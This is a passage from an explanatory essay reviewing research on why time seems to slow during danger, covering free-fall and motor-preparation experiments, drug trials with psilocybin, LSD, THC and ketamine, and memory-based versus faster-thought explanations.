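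Because guessing gives 50% correct, a difference of 7.2 points means that people identified about 14 more target letters in every 100 without guessing, assuming they either saw a letter clearly or guessed. The gain would be useful in sport, because a fast swing is hard to change once it has begun. Hagura and colleagues therefore propose that the brain takes in as much as it can just before the movement starts.

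There are several reasons for caution. Only 11 people took part. Hagura and colleagues had predicted a gain late in the series, but they seem to have chosen to analyse the last 300 milliseconds after seeing where the two averages diverged, which makes a significant result more likely. Part of the difference also came from worse performance by people who stayed still. The end of the letters was the signal to reach, so people about to move had an extra reason to watch the screen closely then. Hagura and colleagues reply that people who stayed still could give the letters their full attention, but they did not test people who waited for an equally important signal without moving.

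Better letter detection might also come from something other than finer temporal resolution, such as greater sensitivity to contrast. Someone who sees each letter more clearly will identify more of them, even if their vision samples the world no more often.

If the gain is real, it may help explain why Stetson and colleagues found none in Dallas. The people who fell into the net had no movement to prepare, unlike a driver in a skid or a pilot whose plane has lost a wheel. But nobody in the letter task was in danger, and a gain that lasts a third of a second might not last through a whole accident.

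Later studies have found the same effect on judged duration. In Binetti, Mancinelli and colleagues' *Perceptual lengthening of visual time throughout learning of hand-reaching actions* (2026), people judged how long a light lasted while they waited to reach for a target. The light seemed longer when they knew where the target would be. The effect grew as people became quicker to start moving during the experiment, and it tended to grow most in those whose reactions sped up most. But people were no better at telling one duration from another.

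*Temporal distortion for angry faces* found the same lengthening when people prepared to push or pull a lever. Angry faces seemed to last longer than neutral ones, but the difference shrank when people prepared to act. This suggests that emotion and preparation work partly through the same process, perhaps arousal, although Hagura and colleagues argued against arousal as an explanation. Both studies support the effect on judged duration, but these duration results don't bear on letter detection, which is the stronger evidence for faster vision.

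Binetti and colleagues note that time seems to expand while people prepare an action, shrink while they carry it out and expand again afterwards. This fits a batter's report that the ball slows down before the swing better than a javelin thrower's report of slow motion during the throw. A 7% change is far too small to look like slow motion in either case.

### Can experts learn to slow time?

Buckley claims that people can learn to enter slow time through experience and training, without intending to learn it, and that some can enter it deliberately. He gives the example of surfers who, during a near-vertical drop down a wave, adjust their boards to exactly the right angle to ride under the breaking lip. Skilled kayakers find the one survivable line over a waterfall, where less skilled ones see only confusion and may freeze or panic. He thinks athletes who "pump themselves up" before a difficult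 performance may be deliberately starting the same process.

Buckley draws on his field observations and narrow escapes, conversations and correspondence with 20 experts, and three car crashes. This evidence helps show what skilled people can do and how some of them describe it. But he did not measure how long anything seemed to last, and a precise turn on a wave shows that the surfer acted quickly, whether or not time seemed slow. He also reports that some practitioners feel complete calm at the moment of greatest danger, with no sense that their thoughts are racing, and he leaves open how the two experiences are connected.

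Skilled players may instead need less time because they anticipate better. Suppose a tennis ball takes 0.5 seconds to arrive and the return stroke takes 0.2. A beginner who needs 0.2 seconds to see where the ball is going has 0.1 seconds to spare. An expert who can tell where the ball is going from the opponent's swing, before it leaves the racket, has 0.3 seconds to spare. The expert has three times as long without seeing or thinking any faster, and might well say that the ball seemed slow. Anticipation would also explain why Buckley's less skilled kayakers saw only confusion, since they didn't know which parts of the water mattered.

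A 2005 study that Hagura and colleagues cite also suggests that training improves decisions more than raw speed. Kida and colleagues reported that intensive baseball practice shortened reaction times when people had to decide whether to respond, but not when they only had to respond as fast as possible. If practice had sped up the whole brain, both reaction times should have fallen.

Testing experts in an activity they have never tried could help separate the two explanations. Anticipation depends on knowing a particular sport, so it should help little in an unfamiliar one, whereas a general ability to slow time should carry over. Behm and Carter (2020), in *Effect of Exercise-Related Factors on the Perception of Time*, found no study that had compared trained and untrained people's sense of time in this way. But they describe elite swimmers who estimated their times more accurately for their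 best stroke than for their weakest, which suggests that knowledge of time in sport can be quite specific.

Anticipation and a real slowing of perceived time could also occur together. In Hagura and colleagues' experiments, the disc seemed to last longer when people knew in advance where to reach. A batter who reads the pitch early can likewise prepare a specific swing sooner, so better anticipation might itself make the ball seem to take slightly longer to arrive.

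## Drug states

Some drugs change people's sense of time for hours, so researchers can test how fast people move, react and remember while time seems slow, which they can't do during a car crash. If time drags for people on a drug but they are no quicker than usual, a slowed sense of time does not require a faster mind.

### What each kind of error would mean

In the internal clock model, a drug could distort the timing of short intervals in at least three ways. It could speed up the pacemaker, distract people so that they count fewer pulses, or make them lose part of a duration they have just stored. The table shows the errors to expect if the drug acts throughout the test and people learned how long a second is when they were sober.

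| Effect of the drug | Estimating an interval in seconds | Producing an interval of a given length | Reproducing an interval just heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster clock | Too long | Too short | About right |
| Weaker attention to time | Too short | Too long | About right |
| Stored duration fades | Little change | Little change | Too short |

The best-known trials of psychedelics used reproduction, in which the errors of a fast clock cancel out, so they could easily miss one.

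### Psilocybin

Psilocybin is the compound in magic mushrooms that causes hallucinations. In *Effects of psilocybin on time perception and temporal control of behaviour*, Wittmann, Carter and colleagues (2007) gave 12 healthy volunteers a placebo, a medium dose (115 micrograms per kilogram of body weight) and a high dose (250 micrograms per kilogram) on separate days. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which one was given on which day. Volunteers heard a tone, waited two seconds and then switched off a second tone when they thought it had lasted as long as the first.

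Psilocybin had no detectable effect on reproductions of tones lasting 1.5 to 2.5 seconds. But 90 minutes after the high dose, when the drug's effects were strongest, people ended their reproductions of 4-to-5-second tones earlier than they had before taking it. This is consistent with the memory of a tone's duration fading. Wittmann and colleagues also attribute the error to memory and attention, partly because reproductions of the short tones stayed normal. Those normal reproductions are weak evidence, because a faster clock would leave reproductions of both short and long tones unchanged.

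*Effects of varied doses of psilocybin on time interval reproduction* (Wackermann, Wittmann and colleagues, 2008) analysed the same data with a model based on two water clocks. In the model, duration builds up like water in a leaking vessel, and a second vessel fills during the reproduction. The person stops when the levels match, which happens too soon because the first vessel has been leaking for longer. The systematic review *The Role of the Serotonergic System in Time Perception* (Akhmirov, Mitiureva and colleagues, 2024) reports that the high dose increased the estimated leak by 44%.

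Suppose each vessel loses 2% of its contents per second normally and 2.9% on the drug. With a two-second pause, a person would reproduce a 4.5-second tone as about 3.97 seconds when sober and 3.77 on psilocybin, a difference of 0.2 seconds. For a 1.5-second tone the difference would be only 0.04 seconds, which a trial of 12 people could easily miss. A steady leak could therefore look like an effect that begins only at two or three seconds.

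Wackermann and colleagues also tested a dose of about 12 micrograms per kilogram, a twentieth of the high dose. It increased the estimated leak by 88%, twice as much as the high dose had, without noticeably changing people's state of mind. The researchers suggested that the second group, who were much older, might have been more sensitive to the drug. Alternatively, estimates from such small groups may be too unreliable to show how the effect varies with dose.

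*The effects of psilocybin on time perception in humans* (Scholle, Wenke and Nekovářová, published online in January 2026) describes a trial that examined felt slowness as well as duration. Twenty-four volunteers took a placebo on one day and about 260 micrograms of psilocybin per kilogram on another. Each time, they waited 260 minutes, until the strongest effects should have passed, and then sorted circles shown for 1 to 3 seconds into "short" and "long". They rated the experience as a whole at the end of the day.

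People on psilocybin said that time had passed much more slowly than usual. But their bisection point rose, meaning that a circle had to stay on the screen longer before they called it long, so the circles seemed shorter to them. Scholle and colleagues interpret the shift the other way. They write that a bisection point of 2.1 seconds would mean that a person had experienced 2.1 seconds when only 2 had passed. But such a person would treat 2.1 seconds as other people treat 2.

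If people were still using standards of "short" and "long" that they had learned sober, the result counts against a faster clock. Weaker attention to the circles would explain it better. Time can also seem to drag on a drug that makes brief intervals seem shorter. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the ratings covered the whole day and people saw the circles near the end of the drug's effects. Ratings of how slowly time passed did not predict the shift in the bisection point.

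### LSD in very small doses

A strong dose of LSD causes hallucinations and elation, either of which could disturb timing. In *The effects of microdose LSD on time perception*, Yanakieva, Polychroni and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid this by using doses that people can barely notice. They randomly assigned 48 people, aged 55 to 75, to receive a placebo or 5, 10 or 20 micrograms of LSD. About three hours later, participants watched a circle for 0.8 to 4 seconds and then tried to hold down a key for the same length of time.

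When asked to hold down a key for as long as a circle had been shown, people on LSD held it longer than people on the placebo, but only for circles shown for two seconds or more. The difference was clearest between 2.8 and 3.6 seconds, where the drug accounted for about 16% of the variation between people. Slower movement can't explain this, because a delay in releasing the key would have lengthened the short reproductions too.

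LSD lengthened people's reproductions of how long they had seen a circle, whereas Wittmann and colleagues found that psilocybin, which acts on the same serotonin receptor, shortened reproductions. Yanakieva and colleagues suggest that LSD may have improved people's attention to the circle or acted on dopamine, which many researchers think speeds up the internal clock. The dopamine explanation works only if the clock ran faster while people watched the circle than while they pressed the key. According to Scholle and colleagues, both the LSD group and the comparison group made their reproductions of the longer intervals too short, but the LSD group's error was smaller. If so, LSD may have partly corrected an error that older people tend to make.

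We can't tell whether time felt slower to these participants. Yanakieva and colleagues report on five questions about the drug's effects, such as whether people felt high or had unusual thoughts, but none was about time.

In a 1959 experiment with larger doses of LSD, 1 to 2 micrograms per kilogram, people tended to underestimate periods of 15 minutes to four hours. We would expect them to overestimate these periods if they judged clock time by their impression that time was dragging. However, each participant gave only one estimate for each length of time.

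### Cannabis

The evidence for a faster clock is strongest for THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis. In *Acute Effects of THC on Time Perception*, Sewell, Schnakenberg and colleagues (2012) gave 44 people intravenous THC in doses of 0.015 to 0.05 milligrams per kilogram. On THC, people gave longer time estimates and produced shorter intervals than on a placebo, as expected if their clock ran faster.

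The effect did not grow with the dose, which is hard to explain if THC simply drives the pacemaker. Frequent cannabis users showed no change. They may have become tolerant or learned to correct for a familiar distortion.

*Cannabis and Its Different Strains* reports the reverse result. It compared 50 regular users before and after they took cannabis with 49 non-users, and the users produced longer intervals once intoxicated. That suggests a slower clock or weaker attention to time. Sewell and colleagues' trial is better evidence about the drug itself because they controlled the dose and used a placebo. But the two studies together show that we can't assume cannabis affects regular users as it affects other people.

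The setting matters too, at least for how fast time seems to pass. One cannabis user told The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, "you think that an hour has passed when it was only 10 minutes", while others said that time went quickly when they used it with friends. Boredom or good company could cause this difference without any change in the internal clock.

### Stimulants

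Stimulants such as cocaine and amphetamine raise dopamine levels in the brain. Scholle and colleagues summarise earlier work in which drugs that raise dopamine made subjective time run faster, while drugs that block one type of dopamine receptor made it run slower. Much of the evidence comes from animals, which can learn to respond after a certain interval but can't say whether time feels slow.

*Cannabis and tolerance* found in a placebo-controlled trial that cocaine also improved attention and psychomotor function, meaning performance on tasks that combine quick perception and movement. Stimulants are therefore the drugs most likely to produce both a faster clock and faster performance.

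In the same trial, cocaine weakened impulse control, which makes timing tasks harder to interpret. Someone who has trouble waiting may end a ten-second interval after eight seconds even if their clock is normal. A researcher who used only a production task could mistake this impatience for a faster clock. This is less of a problem for Sewell and colleagues' THC result, because impatience does not explain why people also gave longer estimates.

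### Ketamine and DMT

Ketamine is an anaesthetic that, in smaller doses, makes people feel detached from their surroundings. It does not seem to make the brain work faster. *Low-Dose Ketamine-Induced Deficits in Arbitrary Visuomotor Mapping in Monkeys* found that a low dose made monkeys slower to plan and make movements.

DMT is a short-acting psychedelic, and less is known about its effect on timing. Akhmirov and colleagues updated their literature search in December 2024, and none of the studies they included had used DMT. Ayahuasca, a South American brew, contains DMT. *Subjective time under altered states of consciousness in ayahuasca users* tested experienced users on two concentrations of the brew while they listened to music during a shamanic ritual. Music and ritual can change people's sense of time without a drug, so this study is a poor guide to the effect of DMT alone.

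### Did people get faster while time dragged?

Wittmann and colleagues point out that a faster clock should bring finer temporal resolution as well as longer estimates, but they did not measure flicker fusion or any similar threshold. The closest test of temporal resolution on a drug was in *NMDA Receptor Antagonist Ketamine Impairs Feature Integration in Visual Perception*. People judged whether a briefly shown texture was horizontal or vertical before a second image masked it, and the experimenters gradually shortened the gap between the two. Someone whose vision sampled the world more often should have done better at short gaps. As the title indicates, ketamine made people worse at combining visual features.

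The best evidence about psilocybin and speed comes from tapping. Wittmann and colleagues asked their 12 volunteers to tap a key first at a comfortable pace and then as fast as they could. At the peak of the high dose, the time between comfortable taps rose 37%, from 692 to 949 milliseconds. The drug had no clear effect on the time between the fastest taps, which stayed at about 150 milliseconds. If psilocybin had sped up the whole nervous system by a quarter, that time should have fallen to about 120 milliseconds.

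In a test of working memory, the volunteers also remembered shorter sequences of boxes that lit up on a screen. They scored higher on a questionnaire scale called "altered time sense", and those with the worst memory tended to score highest on it (a correlation of −0.69). If faster thinking had caused the change in their sense of time, we might expect the opposite. Scholle and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Yousefi, Lietz and colleagues (2025), *Acute effects of psilocybin on attention and executive functioning in healthy volunteers*, as evidence that the drug can impair working memory, attention and the ability to hold back a response.

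Wittmann and colleagues measured changes in the sense of time, but a high score on their measure does not prove that time felt slow. Scholle and colleagues gave almost the same dose and asked about slowness, which people reported. Together, the two trials suggest that psilocybin makes time seem slow without making people faster. Neither trial shows this alone, because no one measured felt slowness and tapping speed in the same volunteers at the same moment.

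Two experiments from the 1960s suggest that psilocybin speeds people up. Wittmann and colleagues describe one in which two people tapped faster on the drug than on the following day without it. In the other, 12 people left shorter pauses between words while on the drug. The tapping result comes from only two people, who may have been bored on the second day. The shorter pauses could come from faster thought or from excitement, which also makes people talk quickly.

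After taking THC, Sewell and colleagues' participants gave longer estimates of duration, as if their clocks were running fast, but other studies found that THC or cannabis worsened performance. *Gone to Pot* reports that attention, working memory and verbal recall got worse in an earlier trial by D'Souza, in which 22 people received 2.5 or 5 milligrams of intravenous THC. For a person weighing 70 kilograms, the smaller dose is within the range that Sewell and colleagues used. *Cannabis and tolerance* reports that cannabis also worsened psychomotor function, which cocaine improved.

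The slowing isn't universal. In *Effects of acute cannabis inhalation on reaction time, decision-making, and memory*, daily users took longer on a gap-judging task but succeeded more often. They may have become more cautious, since the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed. Occasional users showed no significant change.

In *Differential cannabinergic effects on temporal perception and production*, a drug that acts on the same receptors as THC made rats overestimate a 30-second interval and take longer to make forelimb movements. Escelsior, Trabucco and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on cannabis and time and found that overestimation went with reduced movement in preclinical work more generally. A mechanism can therefore lengthen judged time without speeding up the rest of the brain.

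The drug trials count against the narrower claim that time feels slow because the brain is doing the same work at a higher speed, but they don't disprove the faster-thought account. Finger tapping depends on nerves and muscles as well as thought, and an intoxicated person might have more thoughts per second but organise them badly. On the high dose, Wittmann and colleagues' volunteers rated their thinking as moderately disturbed. A rush of disconnected images could make a minute seem full without helping anyone remember a sequence of boxes.

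### Can participants tell what they have taken?

Participants in blinded trials can usually tell when they have received a strong dose of a drug. In *Ketamine induces multiple individually distinct whole-brain functional connectivity signatures*, every participant correctly identified the ketamine infusion. Half of Wittmann and colleagues' volunteers had taken magic mushrooms before, so they could probably recognise the high dose. Scholle and colleagues did not check what their participants guessed they had received.

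Participants' guesses about which drug they took matter most for reports of how time felt, since many people know that psychedelics are supposed to slow time down. Expectation is less likely to explain why someone would stop a four-second tone too early but not a two-second one. The small doses in the LSD trial made the drug harder to guess, although people on LSD were still somewhat more likely to say that they felt a drug effect.

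The trials are also hard to compare. Scholle and colleagues tested people more than four hours after the dose, while Wittmann and colleagues tested them at the peak. Yanakieva and colleagues' participants were on average more than twice as old as Wittmann's. Either difference could help explain why the results disagree, so the drugs themselves may differ less than the findings do.

### When time stops altogether

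People on psychedelics sometimes say that time stopped or vanished rather than slowed down. Wittmann and colleagues cite early studies in which some people said that "minutes appear to be hours" and others that time was "standing still". The first statement is about how much time seemed to pass. The second might mean extreme slowing, or it might mean that the sense of time passing had disappeared.

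To the man on LSD who watched his phone's stopwatch, hundredths of a second seemed to pass like seconds, an apparent hundredfold stretching of time. It makes more sense to treat timelessness as a missing sense of passage, which implies nothing about how much a person thinks or perceives per second. If timelessness were the extreme form of this stretching, a person would have unlimited experience in a finite time, and nothing in the drug trials suggests that.

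A 1977 experiment suggests that people can lose their sense of time and still judge short intervals accurately. Mitrani and colleagues had people on the psychedelics LSD or mescaline identify durations of 0.3 to 1 second. According to *Subjective time under altered states of consciousness in ayahuasca users*, every participant reported losing the sense of time, but the drugs did not affect their answers. Wittmann and colleagues report that only four people took part in the LSD test, so it could have missed a modest effect.

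*Cannabis, lived time, and the disruption of temporal self-experience* describes how cannabis can make the present seem to stretch. Some people also experience "temporal disintegration", in which past, present and future no longer feel connected, and they may feel detached from their own thoughts and bodies. Poor working memory could contribute, because someone who can't keep the last few moments in mind may lose track of their order. In Wittmann and colleagues' psilocybin trial, worse memory was associated with more of this detachment (a correlation of −0.83), and this link was stronger than the one between memory and altered time sense.

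The questionnaires used in drug trials can fail to distinguish slowed time from a sense that time has vanished. Wittmann and colleagues and Scholle and colleagues used different versions of the Altered States of Consciousness scale, which has included statements that time passed painfully slowly, that everything happened too fast to follow, and that past, present and future were one. Wittmann and colleagues report a single score for altered time sense, so a volunteer for whom minutes seemed like hours could have the same score as one for whom time had vanished.

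## Richer memory or faster thought

The free-fall experiment makes it unlikely that danger speeds up vision, and the psilocybin trials suggest that time can drag for people who are no quicker than usual. Neither result explains why a survivor remembers a crash of a few seconds as lasting five minutes. The memory-density and faster-thought accounts both offer an explanation, but neither predicts faster vision, so only other kinds of evidence can distinguish them.

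### Full weeks and long memories

In 1890 the American psychologist William James proposed that a period seems longer in retrospect the more memories it supplies. Taylor quotes his remark that a week of travel and sightseeing "may subtend an angle more like three weeks in the memory". James also noticed that varied and interesting time seems short while it passes, so a traveller's week can pass quickly and still seem long afterwards.

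Robert Ornstein, also a psychologist, turned this observation into a theory in *On the Experience of Time* (1969). He compared the mind to a computer and proposed that people judge an interval's length by how much storage space its record takes up. In his experiments, listeners judged tapes with more sounds to be longer. They also judged a jumbled series of sounds to be longer than an orderly one, presumably because disorder is harder to store compactly. But the estimates grew much less than the number of sounds did. If memory works the same way outside the laboratory, a crash that leaves twice the usual number of memories should seem less than twice as long.

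The number of things remembered may not be the right measure either. In 1978 the psychologists Block and Reed gave people word tasks that were shallow, such as noticing the typeface, or deep, such as thinking about the meaning. People remember words better after deep tasks, yet deep tasks did not make an interval seem longer in retrospect, while a mixture of the two kinds did. Block and Reed concluded that remembered length depends on how much a person's mental context changed. A crash changes the context abruptly and also leaves many memories, so accident reports can't show whether the change or the number of memories matters.

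In 1997 Block and Dan Zakay pooled experiments that compared time estimates made with and without warning, and found that people who were warned gave longer and more consistent estimates. In a larger review of 117 experiments, published in 2010 with Peter Hancock, they found that a demanding mental task shortens estimates when people expect the question, because the task takes their attention away from time, but lengthens estimates when the question is a surprise, because a busy interval leaves more to remember. An accident is busy and the question comes afterwards, so memory should lengthen the estimate.

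Evidence from brain injury is mixed. The patient with a haemorrhage in the left cingulate gyrus, whose answers were too short when asked without warning, also said that time seemed to pass too quickly. This patient had mildly impaired memory for events, which fits the memory-density account. But *Mapping the neural basis of the perception of "flow of time"* also describes 11 patients who had trouble matching their own sense of time to the clock although their memory seemed intact. So people probably don't rely on memory alone to judge how much time has passed.

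Stetson and colleagues conjecture that during a frightening event the amygdala may make a second set of memories alongside the ordinary one. They did not measure how much richer such memories are. If judged length were proportional to the amount stored, the memory of a fall would have to hold 36% more than usual to produce the lengthening they found. For three seconds to seem like five minutes, the memory of them would have to hold as much as the memory of five ordinary minutes.

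That is less absurd than it sounds, because a driver may remember almost nothing from five minutes of routine motorway driving. A dozen details from a skid could exceed what the driver usually remembers from the whole stretch. The woman who was run over by a gravel truck rejected the memory explanation. She told Taylor that new memories can make "a day feel like a day and a half, not seconds into minutes". Her figure is reasonable for a day on holiday, but most of that day is uneventful. A crash is eventful throughout, so new memories could stretch it more.

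### Measuring the world against one's thoughts

Phillips begins with the puzzle of a climber who falls for one second and says that the fall seemed to take ten. If an experience lasts as long as the event seems to last, as people naturally suppose, her experience would have to continue for nine seconds after she hit the ground, although the impact might have knocked her out.

His solution is that people perceive durations only relative to something else, such as their own passing thoughts. The climber's experience lasted one second, but that second contained a great deal of thinking.

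This explains why survivors often say both that the world slowed and that their minds raced. Suppose the climber usually has two thoughts a second and has ten during the fall. She can interpret the mismatch in two ways:

1. If she assumes that her thoughts ran at their usual pace, ten thoughts take five seconds, so the fall seems to have lasted five seconds.
2. If she assumes that the world ran at its usual pace, the fall took one second, so her thoughts seem to have run five times as fast.

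Phillips thinks that people make both comparisons by habit and that the two agree in ordinary life. He argues that if people perceived durations absolutely, it would be hard to explain why they report both a slowed world and faster thoughts. Someone who simply saw the world slow down would have no reason to add that their thoughts had sped up. One of Noyes and Kletti's subjects made the comparison explicitly, saying that their thoughts had become so fast that "my movements, in relation to them, seemed extremely slow".

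Memory still has a part in this account. Phillips accepts that any judgement in seconds, including the climber's, depends on a stored idea of how much thinking or outward change normally fits into a second. He denies only that the slowness arises entirely in recollection.

Phillips applies the idea to timing in general. According to the internal clock model, fear, fever, stimulants and trains of clicks all lengthen judged duration because each speeds up the pacemaker. He suggests that each may speed up thinking instead. In the 1930s the physiologist Hudson Hoagland tested his wife while she had a fever and found that events seemed to take longer when her temperature was higher. Later studies mostly agree, and also find that cooling the body shortens estimates. Warmth increases alertness too, and stimulants sharpen thinking, so these findings fit either explanation. But cold shock also lengthens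 estimates, which suggests that arousal matters as well as temperature.

### Noradrenaline and the sense of normal speed

Arstila limits his version to sudden danger and proposes a mechanism. He reasons that the cause must respond to threat, act within a fraction of a second and affect much of the brain. The locus coeruleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem, meets all three conditions. It is the brain's main source of noradrenaline (norepinephrine), and its fibres reach the whole cerebral cortex. In monkeys, its cells respond to important signals after 100 to 150 milliseconds, before the animal acts.

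According to the research that Arstila cites, more noradrenaline narrows attention, makes it easier to shift to a new target, improves working memory and makes responses faster and more accurate. Neurons also respond sooner to a new stimulus. He stresses that responding sooner would not improve temporal resolution. A live broadcast with a shorter delay shows no more frames per second, and likewise a brain that processes each sight sooner doesn't necessarily take in more sights.

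Faster thinking alone would not make the world look slow, because a person has to notice the change. Arstila compares this to a runner on an unfamiliar route who sees that her heart rate is high. She can't tell whether she is running unusually fast or is unfit until she knows how far she has gone. He supposes that people have a background sense of how much the world normally changes while they shift attention or decide something. A car at 60 miles an hour covers about 8 metres in 0.3 seconds. If a driver's attention moved twice as fast as usual, the car would cover only 4 metres between glances and would seem to be moving slowly.

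He supports this with the case of a patient with Parkinson's disease whose movements had become very slow. The movements felt normal to the patient, but the clock on the ward seemed to run very fast. In a 2006 experiment by Stetson and others, people pressed a key that produced a flash after a short, fixed delay. After they got used to the delay, the experimenters removed it, and the flash seemed to come before the key press. People therefore learn what timing to expect and notice when it suddenly changes.

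Adaptation would explain why coffee doesn't make time seem to slow. Caffeine builds up gradually, so expectations can adjust to any increase in mental speed. Arstila makes the same point about the Dallas tower, where people had time to get used to their arousal before the drop. But adaptation can't easily explain why time can seem slow for hours on psilocybin or LSD, since people have ample time to adapt.

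Arstila also offers a different reading of the comparison with film. When people turn their eyes to a clock, the second hand sometimes seems to pause before it moves, and a similar pause can occur when they turn their attention back to a telephone's ringing tone. If danger makes attention jump quickly from one thing to the next, each glance might bring such a pause. Survivors would then see no more snapshots than usual, but each would seem to last longer.

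### Could memory produce the fast thoughts?

Arstila's main objection is that the memory-density account can't explain why thought seemed to speed up. Suppose a driver has six thoughts during a three-second skid, and a rich memory later makes the skid seem to have lasted 30 seconds. At six thoughts in 30 seconds, he should remember thinking slowly. To remember thinking quickly, he would need to remember many thoughts he never had, and Arstila sees no reason why he would.

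A simpler reply is that people forget most of their thoughts within moments. If a driver has six thoughts in any three seconds but usually remembers only one, then remembering all six from the skid will make his mind seem to have been six times as busy as usual. He did have all six thoughts, but he had them no faster than before. Reports of rapid thought are memories, so we can't tell from them whether people had more thoughts or remembered more of them.

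This reply is weaker for thoughts that guided people's actions. Arstila quotes Heim's remark that people in danger often act on a long and complicated series of conscious thoughts, and he argues that many would have died if they had not thought faster. But the collections include only survivors' accounts, and even among these, successful action is common partly because people like to tell such stories.

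Thinking at normal speed could also explain many of these actions. The Vietnam pilot said that the procedures he needed "were readily available", which suggests he remembered them from training rather than working them out. In The Conversation, Taylor describes a woman who rescued her children from a fire. She handed one child to a girl outside, went back, woke the eldest and picked up the baby. This must have taken much longer than a skid, so she had time to think at normal speed. Her calm and her knowledge of the house may have helped more than any change in her sense of time.

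Buckley's less skilled kayakers also give reason to doubt that danger reliably speeds up useful thinking, because if it did, they should benefit as much as the experts. Buckley himself believes there is a special mechanism for high-speed thought. He suspects that it uses a lot of metabolic energy or has other side effects, which would explain why it is not always active, but nobody has measured either.

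The woman under the gravel truck is a harder case because her thoughts did nothing to save her. She listed about six of them. If her estimate of half a second is right, she had more than 12 thoughts a second. If two seconds passed, she had three a second, which an ordinary mind could manage.

### What would slow time be for?

Arstila asks what evolutionary use there could be in changing a memory after the danger is over, whereas faster thought during the danger would plainly help. Taylor also finds it difficult to see any advantage in remembering accidents in more detail. This objection seems weak, because someone who remembers exactly where a ledge gave way is less likely to stand there again. Overestimating how long the fall lasted could be a harmless side effect of that useful memory, in which case it would need no survival benefit of its own.

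Phillips has a better argument, though he aims it at the internal clock model. If a cave dweller sees a sabre-toothed tiger running towards him, a faster clock that makes the tiger seem slow doesn't help him, because the tiger is as fast as ever. Extra thinking would give him more chance to choose a hiding place, provided he didn't panic and lose control of his thoughts. On this view too, the tiger's apparent slowness is a side effect. Both accounts can link slowed time to something useful, so evolution gives no reason to prefer either.

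Arstila raises another problem for the memory-density account. If survivors only misjudged the crash's duration afterwards, they should believe that it was long, but they describe having felt time slow. Although their conviction can't show whether that feeling arose during the crash or later, the account must still explain how a long estimate becomes a remembered feeling of slow motion, which Stetson and colleagues don't do.

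Langer's precipice experiment is still the most direct evidence that memory isn't the whole cause, because people judged the time before the danger was over. But a faster internal clock or impatience would explain that result just as well as faster thought.

### How fast could a frightened brain run?

Heim wrote that mental activity rose to "a 100-fold velocity or intensity", which is impossible if he meant it literally. A person normally takes about a quarter of a second to react to something they see. At a hundred times the speed, the reaction would take 2.5 milliseconds. A nerve impulse lasts about one millisecond and needs roughly another to pass from one neuron to the next, so a signal could barely cross two neurons in that time. According to Mogensen, the light-sensitive cells of the human eye need 30 to 60 milliseconds just to begin signalling the brain.

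The delay before noradrenaline is released also limits how long thinking could be faster in a very short accident. If the locus coeruleus takes 100 to 150 milliseconds to respond, thinking must run at normal speed until then. In a half-second accident, that leaves 350 to 400 milliseconds in which it could be faster.

Fever gives a rough idea of how much faster a brain can run. Many chemical reactions in the body go two to three times as fast when the temperature rises by 10°C. A fever that raises body temperature by 3°C would then speed them up by about 23 to 39%, and a much higher fever is dangerous. A speedup of that size could make a three-second skid feel about four seconds long. It is also close to the 36% speedup that the free-fall experiment could rule out for the brain as a whole, at least in people who knew they would land in a net.

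The faster-thought account can avoid part of this limit, because people seldom think as fast as they can. Suppose a relaxed driver has one distinct thought every two seconds and an alert one has three a second. The alert driver has six times as many thoughts in the same time, though no neuron has become faster. On Phillips's view, how slow the world seems depends on how much thinking goes on during the event, so this difference would be enough to make the world seem much slower.

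But if more thinking were enough to make time seem slower, a fast game of chess should make the room seem to move in slow motion. Players absorbed in a game usually say that time flew, and the 2010 review found that demanding tasks shorten people's estimates of duration when they know in advance that they will have to give one. Phillips addresses such findings in a separate 2012 paper, which proposes that "attention to the passage of time" is best understood through the role of mental activity in timing. Arstila can reply that the change must be sudden and that chess players have time to adapt. Either reply might be right, but both make the account harder to test, because an increase in thinking is no longer enough to predict that time will seem to slow down.

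Neurons can't run a hundred times as fast, so faster thought can explain the hundredfold reports only if the amount of thinking rises greatly or if we read "five minutes" more loosely, as Arstila does. Memory has no comparable physical limit, but nobody has shown that memories can lengthen an estimate by nearly that much.

### What is an amount of thought?

The sixfold figure depends on being able to count thoughts. Mogensen, drawing on the philosophers Geoffrey Lee and Simon Prosser, doubts that there are natural units for measuring how much conscious thinking occurs. When the woman under the truck pictured herself in a wheelchair at a university dance, she might have had one thought (an image), two (injury and dancing) or more. The same half second could contain four thoughts or ten, depending on how we count.

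This problem is less serious for one person over a short time, because we only need to know whether that person is thinking more than usual. Mogensen allows that human minds may be similar enough for comparisons between people too. He thinks the problem grows as minds become more different, until comparing them is like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

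Arstila's version depends less on counting. An experimenter can time how quickly attention moves between objects, or how long a decision takes, without knowing how many thoughts were involved. Phillips admits that his version is harder to test. A person whose mind is racing, as can happen in mania or extreme anxiety, may do badly on arithmetic or memory tests, so a poor score does not show that thought was slow. He recommends combining people's own reports with measures of performance and bodily measures such as heart rate and pupil size.

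The evidence on whether timing and mental speed change together comes from safe laboratories, and no one has tested this during real danger. The clearest sign that they can change together comes from experiments with clicks, which make tones seem longer and also shorten reaction times. One of those experiments found that clicks helped people do arithmetic faster. The psilocybin trials point the other way.

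### Calm minds and empty ones

Taylor objects that calm does not fit a fight-or-flight response, but this is more a problem for the name of the response than for the mechanism. In Arstila's account, noradrenaline mainly affects attention and speed, and someone can be alert without feeling afraid.

Taylor's examples from outside emergencies are a stronger objection. People told him that time stood still while they meditated or listened to music, when noradrenaline should be low. One wrote that in such moments "my mind is completely empty", the opposite of a rush of thoughts. If these are the same experience as the slow motion of a crash, the faster-thought account must be wrong about both.

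They are probably different experiences. The listener added that time did not apply because there was no self to perceive it, which sounds like timelessness. The philosopher L. A. Paul suggests that time would seem to stand still if nothing changed around us or in our thoughts. Phillips replies that a mind whose thoughts never changed would probably not be conscious, so time could never literally seem to stop. On either view, an empty mind and a racing one would distort time in different ways.

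The survey figures raise another problem for the faster-thought explanation. In both of Noyes and Kletti's surveys, more people reported slowed time than faster thoughts, so at least 7% in 1976 and 11% in 1977 must have reported slowed time without faster thoughts. These people may have thought faster without noticing. Arstila can allow that more easily than Phillips can, because Arstila supposes that people detect their own speed indirectly, from how little the world changes while they act.

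Taylor favours a third account, in which a sudden shock moves people out of their normal state of consciousness, and with it out of their normal sense of time. This might describe what accidents, meditation and psychedelics have in common, but it doesn't predict how quickly people would react or how much they would recall, so it is hard to test in an experiment.

### One chemical, two effects

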